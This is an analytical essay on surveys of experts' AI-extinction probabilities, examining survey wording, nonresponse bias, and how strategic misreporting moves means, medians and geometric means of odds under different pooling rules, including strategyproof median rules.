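Comparing safety researchers with other safety researchers removes some of these differences. Bensinger's complaint about low public estimates led him to survey people in May 2021 who worked on long-term AI questions at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and two university groups. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had run a similar survey in August 2020, with results published in 2021, and received much lower estimates.

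| | Bensinger | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 44 of about 117 (38%) | 75 of 135 (56%) |
| Outcome | The future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | An existential catastrophe due to AI, including through misuse or war |
| Answer format | Respondents typed a probability | Respondents chose from 33 options |
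| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |
| Mean | 40% | 23% |
| Median | 30% | 10% |

Bensinger also asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse because humanity had done too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. This question let him test his prediction, first made in 2017, that 80% of safety researchers would answer above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 eligible respondents (58%) did. Bensinger thought opinion in the field had partly shifted since 2017, but he also accepted that the result cast doubt on his prediction.

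Publicity may lower the estimates people give, but it can't explain why Bensinger's survey and the Clarke survey differed this much, because both were private and covered similar people. There is some evidence that people understate their beliefs in public. A researcher who had collected about 15 earlier estimates found that Bensinger's results were roughly the fourth highest, even though most of the earlier numbers came from people at the same organisations. One or two participants in the discussion also recalled feeling pressure to sound less alarming. But if people revealed their true, higher beliefs whenever they could answer privately, the Clarke survey, a 2008 conference poll and the survey of AI authors should also have produced high numbers, and they did not.

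Bensinger's respondents may have felt a different pressure, because they knew who was asking, and many would have known that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high. He acknowledged that this could have influenced them, as could the forum debate that led to the survey. Some could have inflated their answers to support his side, but others could have been persuaded by the arguments they had just read.

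**Wording.** Clarke's team counted disasters caused by deliberate misuse and AI-assisted war, which Bensinger's question about unintended behaviour mostly left out. Clarke's broader definition should have produced a higher probability, but it produced a lower one. However, Bensinger's phrase "drastically worse than it could have been" may sound milder than "existential catastrophe", and people disagreed about its meaning. Bensinger would have counted the loss of 10% of the future's potential value, while others in the discussion thought that most of the value had to be lost.

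Respondents' comments show how much an answer can depend on how the question is read. One answered 50% but added that on the most plausible narrow reading the figure would be more like 15%. Another gave 56% and said that a literal reading would reduce it to 38%. The first respondent's answer could have moved by 35 points without any change in their beliefs about AI, while the two surveys' means differ by only 17 points.

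Clarke's survey listed its answer options from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen below 10%, only two above 90%, and 20% in the middle of the list. Bensinger argued that offering so many low options made low answers look normal. He also had to scroll through three screens to reach 65%, so the order may have mattered too, though he doubted that it had much effect. Nobody gave the same people both formats, so the size of the format's effect is unknown.

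The five MIRI respondents had a mean of 80%. Bensinger calculated that excluding both them and the 17 people who named no employer, some of whom might also have worked at MIRI, lowers the mean from 40% to 28%. That closes about 70% of the gap with the Clarke survey. But his published subgroup means imply that removing only the five known MIRI respondents would lower the mean to about 35%. The rest of the fall comes from excluding the people whose employers are unknown.

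The remaining five-point difference between the means could easily be chance. Its standard error is about six points if individual answers vary about as much as in the author survey, where the standard deviation was around 25 points. The medians are harder to reconcile, because Bensinger's drops only from 30% to 26% after the exclusions, while the Clarke survey's is 10%. Wording, the answer list or further differences in who was invited might explain this gap. Clarke's team recruited at more policy and general risk organisations, and did not recruit at OpenAI or DeepMind.

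For inflation alone to raise the mean from 23% to 40%, Bensinger's respondents would have had to overstate their beliefs by an average of 17 points. If only a quarter of them exaggerated, they would have had to add an average of 68 points each, for example by stating 78% while believing 10%. A smaller amount of inflation could have contributed alongside the other causes, but comparing the surveys provides no separate evidence of it.

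### Who answers the author survey

A different criticism of the survey of AI authors is that the people who answer it are more worried than the people who don't. A commenter on an AI Impacts post argued that many researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the 2023 survey. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* raised the same problem with earlier expert surveys, since the least speculative people might find the whole issue stupid and not reply.

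Scientific American found researchers who fitted parts of this description. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Van Erven answered and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for extra work from strangers. She suspected that the survey attracted junior researchers and people who wanted to be heard. Critics also pointed to the survey's funding from groups linked to effective altruism and its omission of AI ethics conferences.

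Grace replied to such criticisms in 2025, mainly by showing that some of these biases could have had little effect. About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, and an average of 96% answered each ordinary question they saw. If the people who left or skipped the extinction questions were always the least worried, the corrected medians would be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the current answers, which are both still 5%.

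People who look at the questions and then leave, as Dietterich did, are a larger group, which Grace estimates at about 15% of those who look. Even if all of them would have answered 0%, including them would only lower the median to about the 41st percentile of the existing answers. Most of them probably never saw a question about extinction, because the first one was on the third page.

The much larger number of people who never opened the survey had few clues that it covered risk, because the invitation was vague. In 2022, different combinations of logos, including MIRI's, produced similar response rates. The team also compared participation by demographic group. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as invitees overall and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but their median extinction risk was 10%,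 twice the median for those who had studied in North America or Europe. Correcting for region would therefore either raise the estimate or leave it unchanged.

Nobody has found out what a large sample of non-respondents thinks about extinction. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from the early 2010s, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three people are far too few to settle the matter, and the question was about dates, not danger. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers who answered its survey were less cited and more likely to be academics than those who did not. This fits Mitchell's guess about junior researchers, but Zhang's team saw no worrying level of bias overall.

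We can still calculate how strong the selection would have to be. If worried researchers are k times as likely to respond as the rest, dividing the odds that a respondent is worried by k gives the odds for the whole population. Suppose 40% of respondents are worried, meaning they give a risk of at least 10%. The odds are then 0.67 in the sample, and if k is three, they are 0.22 in the population, a share of 18%. A threefold difference in response rates would therefore more than double the apparent share of worried researchers. A difference that large seems unlikely when the invitation didn't mention risk, but a smaller one is quite possible.

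The most useful evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject, because concern about AI risk is very unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. Grace looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning at most that the subject had come up in a few conversations. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

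These respondents are also unlikely to have misreported to advance a cause they had barely considered, so this result is evidence against strategic inflation as the source of the 5% median. But it doesn't show that 5% is a considered belief, because people who have never thought about a question may pick a number that sounds small.

Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median estimate of 9%. Their median could be higher because committed people inflated their answers, or because respondents had learned more about the arguments. Grace and colleagues point out, when discussing another question, that worried people may also think about the subject more.

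### Effects of wording and answer format

The largest known effect of question format comes from a side experiment to the tournament. Researchers asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction from all causes by 2100. The median was 5% among those asked for a percentage. Another group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave odds in the form "1 in X". One account puts this group's median at 1 in 30 million, and others put it at 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues describe the difference between the two formats as nearly six orders of magnitude, which fits 1 in 15 million better (a ratio of 750,000).

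The experiment introduced the examples and the odds format together, so it can't show which mattered more. Percentages may make people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, and a list of freak accidents may make them think of tiny probabilities. A graduate who had never considered the question could sincerely give either answer.

People disagree about whether AI experts would react the same way. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected the tournament's participants to be less affected, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude would still greatly change the published estimates. If the odds format lowered expert answers by a factor of a thousand,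 a median of 3% would become 0.003%.

Grace doubts that the author survey hides anything like this. A researcher who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy attempt at a tiny number. If a few examples of rare events were enough to correct people's estimates, researchers who had thought more about AI risk should have come across some and lowered theirs, but they give slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons to think most authors don't mean one in a million, but they don't rule out a two- or threefold reduction, and nobody has published a version of the experiment with AI researchers.

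Question format also affected answers within the author survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that AI would outperform humans at every task by certain dates, and asked others for the dates by which that probability would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. The team assigned the formats at random, so differences in motives or in who answered are unlikely to explain the gap.

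### How large a strategic shift would have to be

These effects set a minimum size for any strategic shift that a comparison of surveys could reveal.

| Comparison | Lower figure | Higher figure | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, general question and loss-of-control question | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% | Wording |
| AI authors who had thought little and a lot about the subject | Median 5% | Median 9% | Selection or learning |
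| Bensinger's survey without and with MIRI and unknown employers | Mean 28% | Mean 40% | Who answered |
| AI authors and the Harvard audience | Median 5% | Median about 50% | Who answered, wording and answer options |
| College graduates, odds and percentages | Median 1 in 15 million or less | Median 5% | Answer format |

The author survey has so many respondents that chance hardly matters, but the effects of wording limit how well an analyst can detect strategic reporting. Asking about loss of control raised the mean by 3.2 points, as much as if one respondent in ten had overstated their belief by 32 points. Doubling the median would take less overstatement. At least 41% of respondents already gave 10% or more on each extinction question, so fewer than one in ten would have had to raise their answers to 10%. An analyst who saw either change between two surveys with slightly different questions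 couldn't tell whether strategic reporting or wording had caused it.

Chance can also produce gaps between smaller surveys. For two surveys the size of Bensinger's and Clarke's, with the same spread of answers as before, the means have to differ by about 9.5 points to exceed two standard errors. If one person in five in one of the surveys inflated their answer, each would have to add about 48 points to produce that difference, even if the questions and the mix of respondents were identical.

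Deflation is even harder to detect, because nobody can report a probability below zero. Suppose respondents' true beliefs average 30%, and a fifth of them, whose beliefs also average 30%, report 0% instead. The mean falls by only six points, and chance alone could produce a larger difference.

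## How far false reports move the mean, the median and other pooled figures

Analysts can calculate how much a given number of false answers would change the published figure without knowing which answers are false. The change depends on the contamination share (the fraction of respondents whose reports are not sincere), how far those reports differ from what the respondents believe, and the pooling rule, but not on the respondents' motives.

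The table uses a hypothetical group of 100 people whose beliefs are spread about as widely as those in real surveys. Their probabilities are 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 60%, with ten people at each. The first row gives the pooled figures if everyone is sincere. In each later row one group of ten misreports, except in the last, where two groups do. The trimmed mean discards the ten lowest and the ten highest answers.

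| Who misreports | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.5% | 8.1% | 4% | 2.5% |
| The 3% group says 90% | 21.2% | 15.2% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| The 3% group says 10% | 13.2% | 9% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| The 60% group says 99% | 16.4% | 8.1% | 4% | 3.7% |
| The 60% group says 1% | 6.6% | 4.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| The 5% group says one in a million | 12.0% | 7.5% | 2% | 0.8% |
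| The 3% group says 90% and the 5% group says one in a million | 20.7% | 14.6% | 5.5% | 1.5% |

In the last row, the same twenty false answers raise the mean by two-thirds and lower the geometric mean of odds by two-fifths. A reader therefore needs to know which pooling rule produced a published risk estimate to tell whether misreporting has made it too high or too low.

### The mean

Let c be the contamination share. The mean changes by c times the average shift:

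pooled mean = honest mean + c × (average shift of the misreporters)

If the tenth of respondents whose true estimate is 3% report 90% instead, each adds 87 points, so the mean rises by 8.7 points. The rise depends only on the total number of points added, so one person adding 80 points has the same effect as eight people adding ten each.

Because answers must be between 0% and 100%, misreporters can usually raise the mean much more than they can lower it. Suppose they are a typical tenth of the group, with beliefs that average 12.5%. The mean rises by 8.75 points if they all say 100%, but falls by only 1.25 points if they all say 0%. Someone who believes 5% and wants to lower the mean can lower their own answer by at most five points, so saying one in a billion instead of 0.1% hardly changes the mean.

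The exception is when very worried people understate their estimates. If the 60% group reports 1%, the mean falls by almost half. People who tone down high estimates to sound reasonable can therefore lower a mean more than any number of sceptics who round 1% down to zero.

### The median

A false answer moves the median only if it moves the respondent from one side of the median to the other. If the ten people in the 3% group say 90%, they cross from below the median to above it, and the median rises from 4% to 7.5%. It would also rise to 7.5% if they said 10%, a modest exaggeration that would probably go unnoticed and would add only 0.7 points to the mean.

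A given number of misreporters can move the median only so far. Let c be the share of respondents who misreport. If they all answer higher than everyone else, the half of all answers that lie below the median come entirely from sincere respondents. Sincere respondents make up 1 − c of the group, so the median is the point below which 0.5/(1 − c) of the sincere answers fall. If the misreporters all answer lower than everyone else, all their answers lie below the median, and the sincere answers below it make up only 0.5 − c of the total. The median is then the point below which (0.5 − c)/(1 − c) of the sincere answers fall.

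If a tenth of respondents misreport, the median stays between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the sincere answers. If a third misreport, it can move as far as the 25th or 75th percentile.

The practical meaning of those percentiles depends on how close together the sincere answers are. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found that 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%. Everyone between the 42nd and 62nd percentiles therefore gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably wrote exactly 5%. If sincere answers are distributed this way, false reports from a tenth of respondents can't move the median below 5% or up to 10%.

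On the first extinction question, the median answer is 5% and the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points. Since people favour round numbers, the quartiles are almost certainly 1% and 20%. If a third of the respondents all misreported in the same direction, they could move the median to either of those figures.

### The geometric mean of odds

This rule averages the logarithms of the odds, so a false answer changes that average by c times the average shift in log-odds. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, which gives a simpler form:

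pooled odds = honest pooled odds × kᶜ

Here k is the factor by which a misreporter multiplies their own odds (or the geometric mean of those factors, if they differ). Reporting 90% instead of 3% multiplies a person's odds by 291. If a tenth of the group does this, the pooled odds grow by a factor of 291 to the power 0.1, or 1.76, and the pooled probability rises from 2.5% to 4.3%.

If ten people in a hundred report one in a million instead of 5%, the geometric mean of the group's odds falls to about a third of its value, which lowers the pooled probability from 2.5% to 0.8%. This is because each of the ten divides their odds by about 52,600, and the tenth root of that is almost 3. The same answers lower the arithmetic mean of the probabilities by half a percentage point.

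Under this rule, a false high report can raise the pooled odds as much as a false low one can lower them. Someone who believes 5% could triple the pooled odds by stating 99.96%. But very few people give answers that high, and one would stand out. A false report of one in a million would look ordinary, because at least one in ten superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below one in five million.

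A few people still can't move the pooled odds much without giving absurd answers. To halve the pooled odds alone, one person in a hundred would have to divide their own odds by about 10³⁰. Ten people acting together would each have to divide theirs by only about a thousand. A lone respondent can still do serious damage by answering exactly 0%, which makes the pooled odds zero.

### Breakdown points

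Statisticians compare pooling rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of false reports that can move the pooled figure arbitrarily far. For a quantity with no upper limit, such as income, one extreme answer can move the mean by any amount. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far a false report can move their mean but not how far it can move the geometric mean of the odds.

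| Rule | Breakdown point | Limit on the damage when answers are probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | One percentage point for every 1% of respondents who misreport |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0 | None: one answer of 0% or 100% takes the figure to that end of the scale |
| Trimmed mean, with a share t cut from each end | t | The figure stays within the range of the sincere answers while the contamination share is no more than t |
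| Median | 50% | The figure stays within the range of the sincere answers while the contamination share is below half |

A breakdown point of zero means that a single respondent can push the pooled figure to an extreme, however large the survey. A trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest of 100 answers can discard ten false answers at the top, but an eleventh would count.

These figures describe only the worst case. A rule can be badly wrong long before it breaks down, because staying within the range of the sincere answers is little protection when that range runs from 0.01% to 60%. In the second row of the example, the trimmed mean nearly doubles, from 8.1% to 15.2%, even though it discards all ten of the false 90% answers. It discards a fixed number of answers from the top, so discarding the false answers leaves in the ten sincere 60% answers that it would otherwise have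 removed.

### How many people it would take to turn 1% into 5%

The most quoted figure from the author survey is its median of 5%. If the median of respondents' true beliefs was 1%, at least half of them believed 1% or less, and some of those people must have stated more than they believed.

In the published results, 57.8% of the 2,704 people who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes gave at least 5%, so at most 42.2% gave 1% or less. If the median of their true beliefs was 1% or less, at least another 7.8%, or about 211 people, must have misreported. The number would be higher if anyone answered between 1% and 5%.

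The respondents who did give very low answers set an upper limit on the distortion. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 25% of respondents in the previous wave gave the same outcome a probability of zero. The lower quartile of about 1% on the 2023 extinction question suggests a similar share. If a quarter of respondents openly gave 1% or less, another quarter would have had to believe the probability was that low but report a higher one for the median belief to be 1% or less.

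The required bloc is therefore between about 8% and 25% of respondents. The anonymised answers are public (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so an analyst could replace this range with an exact count for each question.

The bloc would also have to come from people who are unlikely to overstate the risk. Only those who privately believe 1% or less can belong to it, and they make up half of the respondents in this scenario. Between a sixth and a half of them would have to exaggerate a risk they consider small. The people with the strongest motive to inflate their answers have no influence on this median, because their sincere answers are already above 5%. A campaigner who believes 20% and says 80%, for example, doesn't change it.

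This is a strong argument against a deliberate campaign, but the true median could still be 1%. An unworried respondent who writes 5% because it sounds small affects the median just as a strategic one does. If a sixth of the unworried did that, the reported median would be five times too high without anyone trying to influence it.

The median is also less robust in some parts of the sample than in others. AI Impacts found that only 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their current field gave 5% or more on the question about extremely bad outcomes. Their median is therefore below 5%, so the argument for a minimum bloc of 8% doesn't apply to them.

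The mean is easier to inflate than the median. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that 9% of respondents to the 2022 survey gave at least a 50% probability to an extremely bad outcome. The mean answer was 14% and the median 5%. Suppose everyone who answered 50% or more really believed the probability was 5%. Their honest answers would have lowered the mean by at least four points and left the median at 5%.

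The 2022 forecasting tournament gives a second way to estimate the size of the bloc, because its forecasts did have a median of about 1%. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed all 163 forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100, from experts and superforecasters together, and published the results as annual risks. With those converted back to risks over the whole period, and seven forecasts of exactly zero left out, the forecasts are spread as follows.

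| Point in the distribution | Probability of AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Lowest forecast above zero | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | About 1 in a million |
| Median | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 37% |
| Highest forecast | 92% |

If the forecasts between the median and the 95th percentile follow a bell curve in log-odds, about a quarter of the forecasters gave 5% or more. Raising the median to 5% would require half of them to do so, which means a bloc of about 41 people, another quarter of the forecasters, would have to misreport. That assumes everyone in the bloc believes the risk is below 5%. If the bloc's members were recruited at random, a quarter of them would already be above 5%, so the bloc would have to include about a third of all the forecasters.

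The same quarter of forecasters could move the median proportionally further by deflating their reports, because forecasts are much more thinly spread below the median than above it. By the same kind of interpolation, 41 deflaters would lower the median from 1% to a few hundredths of a percent. That is a fall of less than one percentage point, but it reduces the estimate at least twentyfold.

Far fewer people are needed to move a small panel's median. Only 29 AI experts forecast extinction by 2100, so their median of 3% is one person's answer, the fifteenth in order. Apart from two very low outliers, the answers are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.1% to near certainty, with about nine people for each factor of ten. At that spacing, the median would rise from 3% to 5% if two experts changed their answers from below 3% to above 5%. If the experts' true median were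 1%, seven of the 29, again about a quarter, could raise the reported median to 5%. Among the 88 superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%, about 44 would have to answer 5% or more for the median to reach 5%.

Under the other rules, the size of the bloc needed depends on the probability its members report. Suppose the honest pooled figure is 1%, and the members of the bloc also believe 1% but report 90%. The mean reaches 5% when 4.5% of respondents do this. The geometric mean of odds reaches 5% when 24% do, about the same share as is needed to move the median in the tournament. A bloc of one in ten could also raise the geometric mean of odds to 5%, but only if each member reported a probability of 99.9993%.

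### Whether to discard extreme answers

Discarding extreme answers is an obvious way to stop a few people from using them to distort a pooled figure. Sports judges do this to guard against biased scores, and it has mathematical support. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) studies a panel in which some members are truthful and up to k are adversaries, who can see the truth and everyone else's answers and can coordinate their own. The analyst knows k but not who the adversaries are, and aims to minimise worst-case regret. Regret is the extra error compared with an ideal analyst who sees only the truthful reports and knows exactly how they relate to the truth.

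When error is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, and adversaries are not too large a share of the panel, the best rule is to drop the k lowest and k highest reports and average the rest. The maximum share of adversaries approaches half when the experts are very well informed and shrinks when they know little. Above that limit, the analyst can do no better than ignore the panel. Misjudging the number of adversaries isn't disastrous, because regret grows roughly in proportion to the mistake.

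Several of the assumptions don't fit AI risk. In the main model, experts can report only "high" or "low", which rules out errors of five orders of magnitude. The model also treats the experts as equally accurate, and the limit on the share of adversaries depends on that accuracy, which nobody knows for forecasts of extinction. If the analyst measures error by its square, as the Brier score does, even choosing a rule requires knowing how accurate the experts are. An analyst who knows neither the experts' accuracy nor how likely the event was to begin with can do no better than say 50% every time.

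Guo and Kong also show that when experts can state any probability and differ in how much they know, a single adversary can make it impossible to infer the truth from their answers. Suppose one expert knows the truth and says 100%, an adversary says 0%, and everyone else knows nothing and says 50%. If the truth were the opposite, the informed expert would say 0% and the adversary 100%, so the analyst would see the same set of answers. No pooling rule can tell the two cases apart, and a rule that drops the highest and lowest answers discards the informed expert's answer along with the adversary's.

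Nobody knows the truth about AI extinction in that way, but the example shows that trimming assumes people far from the rest are more likely to be dishonest or mistaken than unusually well informed. That assumption is reasonable for most measurements, but much less so when sincere beliefs vary as widely as they do here. Even after months of discussion in the tournament, the 95th percentile forecast, measured as annual risk, was nearly 500,000 times the 5th.

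With a spread like that, which answers count as outliers depends on the scale. A common test flags any answer that lies beyond the nearer quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. In the 100-person example, the quartiles are 0.5% and 15%. On the ordinary percentage scale, the test flags everything above 36.75%, including the ten sincere people at 60%. It can't flag any low answer, because the lower cut-off is below zero. On the log-odds scale, the same test accepts anything from 0.0024% to 97.3%, so it keeps the 60% answers and a false 90% but rejects an answer of one in a million.

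On the first extinction question in the author survey, the percentage version of the test would discard every answer above 48.5%, while the log-odds version would mostly discard sceptics. An analyst could describe either version as a standard test for outliers, so readers could suspect the analyst of choosing strategically, just as they could suspect respondents of answering strategically.

Trimming also distorts the mean when everyone answers sincerely. In the example, it lowers the honest mean from 12.5% to 8.1%, a change of 4.4 points. The ten people at 60% supply almost half of the honest mean, so a mean that leaves them out no longer measures the group's average belief. The false 99% answers that trimming would guard against raise the mean by only 3.9 points, so the untrimmed mean is closer to the group's average belief even when it includes them.

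Trimming doesn't catch moderate exaggeration either. When the 3% group says 10%, the false answers are in the middle of the distribution, so they aren't removed. They have slightly more influence than in the plain mean because the analyst averages 80 answers instead of 100. The trimmed mean therefore rises by 0.9 points, compared with 0.7 for the plain mean.

A test on image-recognition software suggests when it is worth guarding against false reports. Guo and Kong combined the yes-or-no answers of 100 trained models and added adversaries that always contradicted the majority. Plain averaging did well with few adversaries and badly with many. When they instead added a few models that answered at random, averaging did better than a rule designed for the worst case, which was too cautious. Which case a survey on AI risk resembles more depends on how many respondents misreport and whether they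 push in the same direction.

Under the geometric mean of odds, answers of exactly 0% make the pooled figure zero unless the analyst changes or removes them, so even an analyst who would normally keep outliers has to decide how to handle them. In the 2022 author survey, a quarter of respondents answered zero. With that share of zeros, replacing them all with 0.1% gives pooled odds 5.6 times as high as replacing them with one in a million, although no respondent gave either number.

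Grilo left out the tournament's seven forecasts of zero because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. Grilo also supposed that these forecasters meant an astronomically low risk. If so, leaving them out discards the views of the seven most sceptical people, six of them superforecasters. The geometric mean of odds for the other 156 forecasts is about 0.4%. Counting each zero as one in a million lowers it to about 0.3%, and counting each as one in 100 billion, the lowest forecast anyone else gave, halves it to about 0.2%.

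Replacing extreme answers with a fixed limit keeps the respondents who gave them in the sample but restricts their influence. If the limit is one in a million, the analyst has to count every lower answer as one in a million, not only the zeros. If only the zeros were changed, a respondent who wrote 0% would count as more worried than one who wrote one in a billion.

Researchers can also exclude answers that contradict each other, however high or low they are. When Grace and colleagues asked when AI would reach various milestones, they removed answers that gave a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later date than by an earlier one, a mistake that 196 participants made. This test works equally well on optimists and pessimists, and it doesn't depend on the choice of scale. No similar test is possible for the three extinction questions, because each respondent saw only one of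 them.

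## What happens when respondents anticipate the pooling rule

A respondent who expects other people to misreport has a reason to misreport too. If one camp overstates its probabilities, the other can understate its own to bring the pooled estimate back down, and the first can then go higher still. Game theorists call the result an equilibrium when no respondent could get a pooled estimate they like better by changing only their own answer.

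### Two people and an average

Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, start with the smallest case. Two people each report the probability of an event, and society takes the mean. It then splits its wealth between an investment that pays off if the event happens and one that pays off if it doesn't, in proportion to the pooled probability. If x is the pooled probability and p is a person's own belief, that person's expected benefit is

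p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

This is highest when x equals p. Both people want society to invest well, and neither gains from alarm or reassurance as such. But each thinks their own probability is right, so each wants the pooled figure to match it.

A person who wants the average of two answers to equal p has to report 2p minus the other person's answer. If that is below 0% or above 100%, the best they can do is report the nearer limit. Suppose Ann believes 2% and Ben believes 20%.

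- If both are honest, the average is 11%.
- Ann would have to report −16% to bring the average down to 2%. She reports 0, and the average falls to 10%.
- Ben reports 40%, which brings the average to exactly 20%.
- Ann is already at 0 and can't respond.

Ben gets the figure he wanted because he had more room to move his report than Ann did. When both beliefs are below 50%, the pooled figure always equals the higher one, and when both are above 50%, it equals the lower one. If they are on opposite sides, one person reports 0%, the other reports 100%, and the pooled figure is 50%. In all three cases, the pooled figure is the median of Ann's belief, Ben's belief and 50%. Economists call the 50% a phantom voter because it counts as a vote that nobody cast.

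### A hundred people

In a larger group, anyone whose belief is above the pooled figure wants to raise it and reports 100%. Anyone whose belief is below it reports 0. The only people who might report something in between are those whose belief equals the pooled figure. The mean of a set of zeros and hundreds is just the share of hundreds, so the contest settles where the pooled figure equals the share of people who believe something higher. Chambers and colleagues show that for n people this is

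pooled figure = median of (p₁, …, pₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n)

The hypothetical population has 100 people, whose beliefs run from 0.01% to 60%. Adding 99 phantom voters, at 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, gives 199 numbers with a median of 20%. The twenty people who believe 30% or 60% report 100%, and the other eighty report 0%. The published mean is therefore 20%, compared with 12.5% if everyone had reported honestly.

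The individual answers no longer show what each person believes, because someone who believes 0.01% gives the same answer as someone who believes 15%. The pooled figure is still informative, because it can only be 20% if about a fifth of the group believes more than 20%. Chambers and colleagues prove that the pooled figure equals the odds in a racetrack-style betting pool in which everyone stakes the same amount and bets to maximise their expected winnings. But it gives only one point of the distribution of beliefs. The result would still be 20% if the eighty people at the bottom all believed 19%, or if the twenty at the top were all certain of catastrophe.

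The same method gives a rough figure for the 2023 survey of AI authors. On the first extinction question, the upper quartile of the answers was almost certainly 20%. If those answers were sincere and the same people had all played this game, the mean would have been between 20% and 25% instead of the published 16.2%.

*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) finds that people still report 0 or 100% under a trimmed mean, unless the rule discards everything except the median. Even a discarded extreme answer helps the respondent, because it keeps a less extreme answer at that end from being discarded. More trimming does bring the equilibrium figure closer to the median belief.

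The table applies this reasoning to the 100-person population. The trimmed mean again drops ten answers from each end.

| Pooling rule | Everyone sincere | Everyone plays the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.5% | 20% |
| Trimmed mean | 8.1% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds, with answers limited to between 0.0001% and 99.9999% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Median | 4% | 5% |

Under the trimmed mean, the ten people who believe 15% bring the pooled estimate to exactly 15% by each reporting 20%. The geometric mean of odds needs a limit on answers. Without one, any one person could always bring the estimate to their own belief with a sufficiently extreme answer, and someone else could always move it again by changing theirs.

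The median moves only because the number of people, 100, is even. The analyst averages the two middle answers, 3% and 5%, which recreates the game between Ann and Ben. With an odd number of people, or an analyst who always takes the upper of the two middle answers, the median would be the same whether people answered sincerely or strategically.

### Rules that give nobody a reason to misreport

A pooling rule is strategyproof if no respondent can bring the result closer to their own belief by misreporting. The median of an odd number of answers is strategyproof. For example, if someone truthfully reports 3% and the median is 5%, they would prefer a lower median but can't produce one. Any other answer below 5% would leave the median unchanged, and an answer above 5% could only raise it or leave it unchanged.

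The economist Hervé Moulin identified every rule with this property in 1980. His theorem, restated in Laraki and Varloot's *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (2021), assumes that preferences are single-peaked. This means each person has one favourite figure and, on either side of it, never prefers a more distant figure to a closer one. Under this assumption, a rule that treats all n respondents alike is strategyproof if and only if it takes the median of their answers and those of n + 1 phantom voters, which the analyst fixes in advance. If the rule must also return any figure that all respondents give, such as 5%, one phantom has to be at 0% and another at 100%. These two cancel out, leaving n − 1 phantoms.

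Moulin's list excludes the mean, the trimmed mean and the geometric mean of odds, but it includes a rule that gives the same result as the mean does in equilibrium. An analyst who expected everybody to answer strategically under the mean could announce this rule instead, and publish the median of the answers and 99 evenly spaced phantoms. Nobody would then gain by lying, the published figure would still be 20%, and the hundred answers could be informative.

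Strategyproofness doesn't determine where the analyst should put the phantoms. If ten of the 99 are at 0 and the rest at 100%, the rule returns the 90th lowest answer, which is 30% in this population. If ninety are at 0, it returns the tenth lowest, which is 0.01%. Respondents have no reason to lie under either rule, but the pooled estimates differ by a factor of 3,000.

It also doesn't make the figure accurate. Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the median approaches the truth as a group grows if its members judge independently and each is more likely than not to avoid overestimating, and also more likely than not to avoid underestimating. People who form their views of AI risk from the same few arguments don't judge independently.

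### Several questions at once

Surveys on AI risk usually ask for more than one probability, such as those of extinction and disempowerment, or of catastrophe by several dates, and the answers have to be consistent. Strategic answers can then distort even a probability on which everyone agrees. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, two people both believe that the second of three possible outcomes has a 50% chance. One thinks the remaining 50% belongs to the first outcome, and the other thinks it belongs to the third. If their answers are pooled by taking the mean, each exaggerates the probability of the outcome that the other rules out, and the pooled figure for all three outcomes is 33%. Both would have preferred the average of their honest answers, which is 25%, 50% and 25%.

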